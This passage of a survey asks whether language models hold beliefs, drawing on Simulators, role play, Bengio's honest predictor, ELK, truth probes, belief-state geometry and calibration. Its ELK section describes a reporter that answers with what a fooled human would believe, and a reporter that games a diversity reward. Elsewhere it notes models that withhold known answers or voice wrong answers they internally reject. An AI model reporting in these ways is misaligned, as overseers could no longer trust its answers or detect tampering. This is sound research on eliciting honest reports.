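A single next-token distribution can't show whether the model is mixing two kinds of author, since one author in real doubt could produce the same number. Longer text can give some evidence. If the answer is "yes", the probability that the author believes the myth rises to 0.270 / 0.305, or 89 percent. If the text then asks about an unrelated myth, and each kind of author answers "yes" with the same probability as before, the probability of another "yes" is about 0.80, compared with 0.09 if the first answer had been "no". An author with independent doubts about both myths would not show this difference. A habit of repeating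 the last answer could also produce it, so a test should include myths for which the false answer is "no", such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice.

This view underlies *Simulators* (2022), an influential post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous author janus, which compares a model trained on text to the laws of physics. The model is the simulator, and the characters and writers that appear in its output are simulacra. A simulacrum may have goals and opinions, but these need not belong to the simulator, just as people's aims don't belong to the laws of physics that govern them. On this account, a wrong answer may be a good prediction of what a mistaken person would say.

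Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They described a chatbot as playing a character, and the underlying model as maintaining many possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows down. For example, they described a guessing game in which the model need not have chosen an object in advance. They warned against treating an alarming reply as revealing the model's real self, because they saw it as "role play all the way down". If they are right, a small probability on a threatening reply may reflect the threatening characters in the training text rather than anything the model plans to do.

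Wagner and Abend give a formula of the same shape. They write f for a way of turning beliefs into an answer, such as reporting what one saw or guessing the likeliest outcome, and sum over all of them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_f p(f | prompt) × p(f gives the answer)

The weight p(f | prompt) is proportional to p(f) × p(prompt | f). Reward in post-training can raise the prior weight p(f) of some ways of answering, while examples in the prompt change p(prompt | f), which measures how well each way of answering fits the prompt. In the Great Wall case, raising the expert's weight from 0.7 to 0.98 would lower the probability of "yes" from 0.305 to 0.067, even if the network's representation of the Wall didn't change. But reward could produce the same drop by changing what each author writes, or by teaching the network something about the Wall, and the new probability isn't enough to tell which of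 these changes occurred.

The mixture argument is strongest for base models, because post-training puts most of the weight on one character, the helpful assistant, and an average over many authors then describes most answers poorly. Wagner and Abend also argue that such an average would be a bad target. They use survey figures in which 80 percent of American adults say the Earth is round, 10 percent say it is flat and 10 percent are unsure. A model that sampled its answers from that distribution would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. Lake and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that models trained on human feedback tend instead to combine several positions in one response.

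The role-play account can still hold after this change, because an assistant is also a character, and what it says may differ from what the network represents as true. An assistant that post-training has made agreeable might tell a user that the Wall is visible. But for any answer, there is some character who would give it, so the account predicts little unless someone specifies the character beforehand. And if training for truthfulness can produce beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues suggest, the assistant's answers may sometimes express them.

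### A predictor that separates claims from facts

Some researchers want to build the distinction between text and truth into training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system might return 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

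The first step is to relabel the training data. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven theorems become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date attached. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society published this claim in 2025. For each record of the form "someone wrote X", the training procedure must then include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor must assign that hidden statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain the data.

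In the Great Wall example, the probability that the Wall is visible can differ widely from the probability that the next author writes "yes". Suppose experts write "yes" 95 percent of the time if the Wall is visible and 5 percent of the time if it isn't, while believers write "yes" 90 percent of the time in both cases. A believer's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence. An expert's "no" has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19, for the claim that the Wall is visible. Starting from even odds, two experts who independently write "no" reduce the probability that the Wall is visible to about 0.3 percent, however many believers disagree. The probability that the next author writes "yes" can still be 30.5 percent. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle give this second probability too, because "the next word is 'yes'" is also a statement with a probability.

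The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and all the recorded data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior without choosing its answers for their effects, so an honest predictor can be wrong. They therefore forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the system makes its predictions. They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause a specified harm. The limit is low only if such predictors are rare at every level of loss and training doesn't favour them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither how rare these predictors are nor how much training favours them can be computed directly in practice.

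Separating text from truth depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that facts explain what people write better than other claims do, because a single fact can account for many texts by different authors. The second is that "X is true" comes to mean what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. Bengio and colleagues expect paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to determine this meaning, since a wrong interpretation would fit some of this material badly. They present both assumptions as premises for others to test. They have not completed an algorithm for relabelling the data, and they report no experiments.

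One objection is that outside mathematics and science the data contain very few statements marked as facts, so the predictor may not learn what the label means there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden statements give it practice in every field. But practice doesn't ensure that the predictor's mistakes about the label get corrected. In a field where no measurement settles who is right, "X is true" could come to mean something like "reliable sources accept X", and training would seldom penalise the difference. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that he couldn't completely rule out such a drift in meaning and suggested tests to detect it.

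Bengio and colleagues also offer a guarantee about confident answers. As training continues, the share of questions on which the predictor gives a probability above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.90 should shrink to zero, and likewise for confident answers at the low end. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. Even if the guarantee holds, it is one-sided. Bengio explained that a user could trust a confident answer, but "unknown" might mean that the system knows and doesn't tell. He considers this enough for safety if people treat uncertainty about harm as a reason not to act.

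The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says critics outside the project doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, given how fast and expensive frontier AI has become. Bengio and colleagues concede a more basic limit, which is that the predictor is still a neural network and its internal states could contain beliefs it can't express as statements. Its stated probabilities would miss those beliefs.

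## The view that beliefs lie in internal states which the output reports only in part

A network may represent facts about the world while it computes an answer, even if only part of that information reaches its output probabilities. People who hold this view accept that developers train language models to predict text, but they don't think this rules out beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare a model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Representing what Sting does for a living could likewise help a network predict what people write about him. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

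### Translating the network's knowledge or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's current view and a proposed plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict that video, the predictor presumably has to work out that the tampering will happen, but the video doesn't show it.

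The developers could add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions by using the predictor's internal computation. They would train it on simple cases in which people can check the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe and answers with that. As long as people answer correctly, the two reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, and they differ only on plans that fool people.

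Training favours the simulator if the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 2 percent of the training questions in a predictable way. A translator can't predict these mistakes, so the best it can do is give its own answer a probability of 0.98, for an average log loss of 0.098 nats. A perfect simulator predicts the mistakes too, so its loss is close to zero.

An assistant's answer probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the network's internal state implies a 90 percent chance that the diamond is gone, and someone asks whether it is still in the vault. A direct translator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10. A human simulator gives it 0.98, because nearly everyone who saw the video would say yes. The 0.98 accurately estimates what a person would answer. The 2 percent on "No" may reflect the occasional suspicious viewer rather than the network's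 own information about the theft. On questions that people can check, both reporters give the same probabilities, so those answers are no evidence of which reporter produced them.

Adding a term to the loss might favour the translator, but such terms can have loopholes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a scenario that fits the video, then answering as if that scenario were real. The whole argument concerns the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. But if the two reporters have the same loss, a low loss is no evidence that the reporter is honest.

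### What a single distribution leaves out

Even when no deception is involved, a next-token distribution can omit information the model needs to predict later tokens. Suppose half of all texts read "H . H" and the other half "T . T". After the first letter, the next token is "." with probability 1 in both cases, so the two distributions are identical and have zero entropy. A model that kept only this distribution would lose the letter and could predict the last token with at best 50 percent accuracy, for a loss of 0.693 nats, compared with zero for a model that kept the letter. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) states the general point that merging two states with the same next-token distribution can worsen later predictions.

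A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at the first letter when it reaches the last token, so it doesn't need to keep the letter in the vector from which it computes the next token. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a next-token predictor can be perfect even when this vector lacks the information needed to predict the rest of the text. The unembedding matrix W usually has many more rows than columns, so a complete list of logits at full precision determines the final hidden state h. If two distributions match exactly, the difference between the texts must lie in earlier layers or at other positions. In a real model, the distributions after "H" and "T" would probably differ slightly in the tail, but nobody could easily tell what those differences meant.

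In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained networks keep such information. They generated text with hidden Markov models, which move between states and produce a token at each move. A reader of the text can't see the current state, but can work out the probability of each state. These probabilities are called the belief state, and an ideal reader updates them by Bayes' rule with every new token.

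One of their examples is a process that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point would have these belief states:

| Text so far | Chance that the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, with probability 2/3 |
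| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1, for certain |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0, for certain |

The next-token distribution is the same in all three rows, with an entropy of 1 bit. After "01" the reader knows exactly where the process is, so all of the entropy comes from the random digit. After "10" all of it comes from not knowing where the process is. The reader therefore can't tell from the entropy alone whether it comes from ignorance or from randomness in the text.

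Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes and used linear regression to predict the ideal reader's belief state from the hidden states. The first, Mess3, has three states, and its belief states form a fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from the final layer. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every predicted point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. But in Mess3 the belief state can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so this result doesn't show that the hidden states contain more information than those probabilities.

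The second process writes two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. Here the regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but worked on all the layers combined. Distances between belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token distributions explained 31 percent. The network had kept distinctions that its next-token probabilities didn't show. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network used these distinctions.

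Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the result to six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 such processes, most of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes explained 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the belief states. The models' predictions became much worse when Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that the probe reads with an unrelated belief state, while edits that kept the right belief state did little harm. This difference is evidence that the models use the information.

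A defender of output probabilities can reply that a belief state concerns future text, so it eventually shows in the output. Anyone who adds "." after "H" can read the letter from the next distribution. This is a good reply for these processes, and it limits the result to single distributions. It fails for the diamond, because a safe diamond and a stolen one can produce the same video forever. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the predictor represents the theft either, since an ideal predictor doesn't need to distinguish two situations that will always look the same. Christiano and colleagues have to assume that it represents the theft on the way to its prediction. A belief state also describes the process that produces the text, which for ordinary text includes who is writing as well as what is true.

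### Reading truth from hidden states

To find out what a model represents in cases like Sting or the diamond, researchers have mostly trained probes on true and false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), whose work Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined, labelled about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. Probes trained on five of the topics classified statements on the sixth fairly accurately. But people have to label the training statements, so the probes can't be trained on the cases that matter most in the diamond example, where people don't know the answer.

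Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-no question, the researchers give the model one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the hidden states. They subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then turns the two states into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

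L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises the easy solution of giving 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
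| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the method finds two opposite groups without showing which is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test questions, so accuracy can't fall below 50 percent. The table also shows why the probe's probabilities aren't credences. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe can always lower its loss by moving from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

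Across ten datasets and five older models, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time. Comparing the models' answer probabilities, corrected for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most weren't affected, but one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent correct, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. That model seems to have kept the right answer inside while giving a wrong one, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without making it imitate mistakes.

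Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA 30B, an open model from 2023. Probes trained on labelled statements were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would have scored about 18 percent, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

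Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. In two of the three layers tested, the probe gave nearly every plain statement a probability near 1 and nearly every negated one a probability near 0, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages as Burns and colleagues did. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even if the subtraction works, the next most prominent difference between the two texts may not be knowledge.

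More data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it would fix the method. Many properties, such as being commonly believed or appearing in textbooks, coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label. Requiring consistency doesn't rule them out. A probe that tracked common belief might give 0.9 to "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and 0.1 to its negation, with a loss of only 0.01. Such a probe would be an internal version of the human simulator. Unlike the accuracy figures, this objection doesn't depend on the model's size or age.

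Levinstein and Herrmann also object that even an accurate probe may not be detecting a belief. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She makes accurate forecasts by reversing what he says. Her forecasts depend entirely on his advice, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys stocks according to his own beliefs. A probe could likewise use a model's hidden states to make accurate predictions that the model doesn't believe.

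### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets out four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. All four are matters of degree. The first is accuracy, which means that the representation should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. The condition doesn't rule out false beliefs on other questions.

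The second condition is coherence. The strength of the belief that Paris is in France should fit with the strength of the belief that it isn't, and rewording a statement shouldn't change the result. The third condition, uniformity, requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because we want to read beliefs on questions we can't answer ourselves. They cite some evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated.

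The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output, as one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and observing the result. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. The test is harder when the model's aims are unknown, because a truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but use them differently.

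A signal that is accurate, coherent and uniform is more likely to track the truth. The fourth criterion, use, covers the other half of the working definition of belief, which is that a belief guides behaviour. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's are trained for accuracy, and probes like those of Burns and colleagues for coherence, but neither kind is trained to find a signal that the model uses.

### Beliefs and choices in a flight recommender

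*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared decoded beliefs with choices in a task where the right belief can be calculated. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user prefers. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. An ideal assistant uses Bayes' rule to work out what these preferences probably are, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

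In their main experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues used two versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from 2024. One had been trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the other on the flights that users preferred. They took each model's choice from the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2" and "3", and used linear probes to decode its beliefs about the user. The choice and the beliefs are distinct, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. If the first flight is both the cheapest and the shortest, a high probability on "1" doesn't show whether the model thinks the user cares about price or time.

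| Measure | Trained on the ideal assistant | Trained on users' preferred flights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choices match the ideal assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Choices calculated from its decoded beliefs match | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Choices follow an inserted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |

For the second row, Tsvilodub and colleagues put each model's decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula. The resulting choices were hardly better than those of the model trained on the ideal assistant, but they were 9 points better than the other model's. The other model's hidden states therefore contained information about users that its choices did not fully reflect. The token probabilities were also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The two models assigned their chosen flights average probabilities of 0.74 and 0.72, while the ideal assistant assigned its own choices an average of 0.46.

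The third row tests whether the model uses the beliefs encoded in its hidden states. Tsvilodub and colleagues partly replaced the hidden states with the average state for users who had, say, a strong preference for low prices. They checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. A model that ignored the edit would score about 0.5. The model trained on the ideal assistant mostly followed the inserted belief, and a random edit of the same size had almost no effect. The other model scored close to chance, although a probe could decode beliefs from it too. Part of this difference may come from the test, because the researchers chose which layers and positions to edit by looking at the first model.

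Even in the model that did use its beliefs, they remained readable in the upper layers, where editing them had no effect, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then. But a failed edit doesn't prove that a model ignores a belief. Changing a single layer at a single position did nothing in these models, and the successful edits covered eight layers and 33 tokens. So when a probe reads "no" from a model that outputs that Sting is a police officer, the model may have a belief that it doesn't report, or the probe may have found information that the model never uses. We can't tell which from the probe's accuracy, and an edit can settle the question only if it reaches every place where the model keeps the information.

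## Whether token probabilities and entropy measure confidence in a claim

A model asked whether Sting is a police officer may give "No" a probability of 0.8. The answer is right, but that doesn't show whether 0.8 was a good estimate, because the answer would have been the same at 0.6 or 0.99. Researchers therefore judge these probabilities over many questions. A model is calibrated on a set of questions if about 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other probability.

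### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually sort a model's answers into bins by confidence. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. In this invented example, 200 answers fall into three bins:

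| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.0750 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it measures only overconfidence. For this table, that version would be 0.0875.

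A low ECE doesn't show that the scores can separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 145 of its 200 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.725, its ECE would be zero, but its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to all its answers in history and chemistry, and is right 90 percent of the time in history and 50 percent in chemistry. It is calibrated on an equal mix of the two subjects but not on either one alone. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the 0.7 on one chemistry answer can be far off even if the model is calibrated overall.

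### P(True), GPT-4 and the effect of post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse.

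For questions without answer options, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" introduced a score called P(True). The model first writes an answer. It then reads the question and its answer together and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Without worked examples, this score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

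The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots accuracy against the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Before post-training, the probability of an answer generally matched its chance of being right. After post-training, the two matched significantly less well on the same questions.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in an assistant made from their base models, but they found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three tests. With two options, that change divides a logit margin of 2.94 by 2.5, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76 but keeps the options in the same order. In that assistant, post-training seems to have mostly enlarged the logit margins and preserved the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that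 adjusting the temperature could not fix.

The same probability can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time. Answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right 55 percent of the time.

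### Reinforcement learning and entropy

Developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence, measured as above, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

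In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its right solutions before training. Training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong solutions and narrowed the gap between them. The probabilities therefore became less useful for telling right solutions from wrong ones, which is a worse problem than a change of scale.

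Entropy usually falls at the same time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Rewarding successful solutions makes them more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, and the next round of rewards narrows the distribution further. Any mixture of right solutions would earn the same reward for correctness, so the narrowing must also depend on how training proceeds. Ma and colleagues argue, however, that rewarding correctness alone must end with all the probability on a single right solution.

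Experiments by Jin and colleagues support this. Adding a small reward for entropy reduced both the narrowing and the overconfidence, and penalising entropy made both worse. In another run, they held entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on a mathematics contest still rose, ending higher than with ordinary training. A model can therefore improve without its distributions narrowing, and a fall in entropy during training does not by itself show that the model has learned more.

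A distribution can also narrow without losing useful information. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that assistants give less varied responses than base models largely because post-training removes unhelpful material and merges several possible responses into one. They found little evidence that it suppresses useful information. But their finding is about what the responses contain, and a model can keep that content while its probabilities become a worse guide to whether the content is right.

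Post-training also changes which questions a model answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that this kind of training often turns refusals into confident answers. A fair comparison of calibration before and after training therefore has to use only questions that both versions attempted.

### What entropy mixes together

Even a base model can have low entropy without knowing the answer, or high entropy without being in doubt. One reason is that synonyms split probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. A model may know that he needs a bath but give most of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Puddle" can then get more probability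 than "whirlpool bath" because it is a more common word.

Their remedy is to divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a bare prompt such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the bare prompt, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0001. The ratios are 100 and 20, so the method picks "whirlpool bath". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a test of common sense from 61.0 to 66.7 percent, but lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 73.5 to 63.3 percent.

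*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the leading option stays ahead, however synonyms are grouped, if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the earlier *Fight Club* example, "Yes" had 0.60, "No" had 0.10 and everything else had 0.30, so grouping synonyms could not have put "No" ahead, though how confident the model was remained open to dispute.

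High entropy can also come from real randomness rather than ignorance, as in the earlier example of a process that writes a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. Questions with many right answers, such as "Name a country in Africa", produce high entropy too.

Current assistants often fail in the opposite direction. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests with known odds and read the token probabilities. They worded each request in two ways, first plainly and then with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random", and averaged five runs of each version. The table shows three of the requests in the second wording.

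| Request | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek | Correct entropy (bits) | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 2.58 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5.29 | 2.98 | 1.1 |

Both models answered "heads" every time and rolled a 4 every time. Asking for a random choice sometimes made the choice less random. DeepSeek's average probability for the card it drew rose from 0.6 to 0.994 when the request specified a uniform draw. The entropies are slight underestimates because the companies reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, but that can't explain the coin or die results.

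Yet in conversation both models described the correct odds. The model was asked to produce one result, so the 0.999 on "heads" is its probability of producing that result, not its credence that a fair coin will land heads. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, found that models' probabilities also fail to follow odds stated in the prompt. They used problems such as drawing a marble from a bag with 17 red and 99 blue ones, where "blue" should get a probability of 99/116, or 0.85.

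Entropy can also be low when a model is wrong. A model may repeat a popular myth with a probability near 1, and nothing in the distribution distinguishes this from knowledge.

Averaging entropy over a longer answer is also a problem because the average depends on what kinds of tokens the answer contains. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that, in five open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, entropy averaged 0.54 at words that carry meaning and 0.05 at digits. An answer full of calculations may therefore look more certain than one in prose, regardless of which is correct.

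### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, removed the effect of synonyms by calculating entropy over meanings. Their method samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes that judgment. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences s that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

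P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

A simpler version replaces the probabilities with counts. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 4 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 3 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 2 | Paris |
| "Rome" | 1 | Rome |

The four wordings have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping them into two meanings gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. Grouping doesn't lower the entropy if the answers all differ in meaning. A model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, five times and "KRAS G12D" five times. The entropy is then 1 bit with or without grouping, which is a correct sign that the answer is arbitrary.

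Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It predicted which answers were wrong with an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final hidden state. The version based on counts did about as well as the one based on probabilities, so a user can apply the method without access to token probabilities.

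The method can be wrong about whether two answers mean the same thing. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method counted these as different answers and rated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the method doesn't separate randomness from ignorance and isn't meant to catch errors that a model makes consistently. For example, if a model repeats the same myth in ten different wordings, its semantic entropy is zero.

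Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size.

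Many post-trained models were not well calibrated and were typically overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that training on people's preferences is one cause. The base model was well calibrated, and so was a version trained to imitate good answers, which still involves log loss. A version trained further on which of two answers people prefer was badly miscalibrated.

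Written reasoning also made even base models poorly calibrated in mathematics. When a base model reasoned through a school mathematics problem 50 times, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. If 60 percent of the samples agree, the method assigns a confidence of 0.6 to an answer that is nearly certain to be correct. This matters because most current models reason before they answer.

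### Calibration without a credence

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute calibration in base models to the way log loss rewards small corrections. If a model is 70 percent confident in its answers to some group of questions but is right only 60 percent of the time, lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce its average loss. Training should find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict in advance how its answers will be distributed, which doesn't require identifying the right answer.

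They tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated where the add-on did better. This explanation does not involve beliefs about particular questions. A model could be calibrated because it has learned how often answers of a certain kind are right, as in the earlier example of 0.725 for everything.

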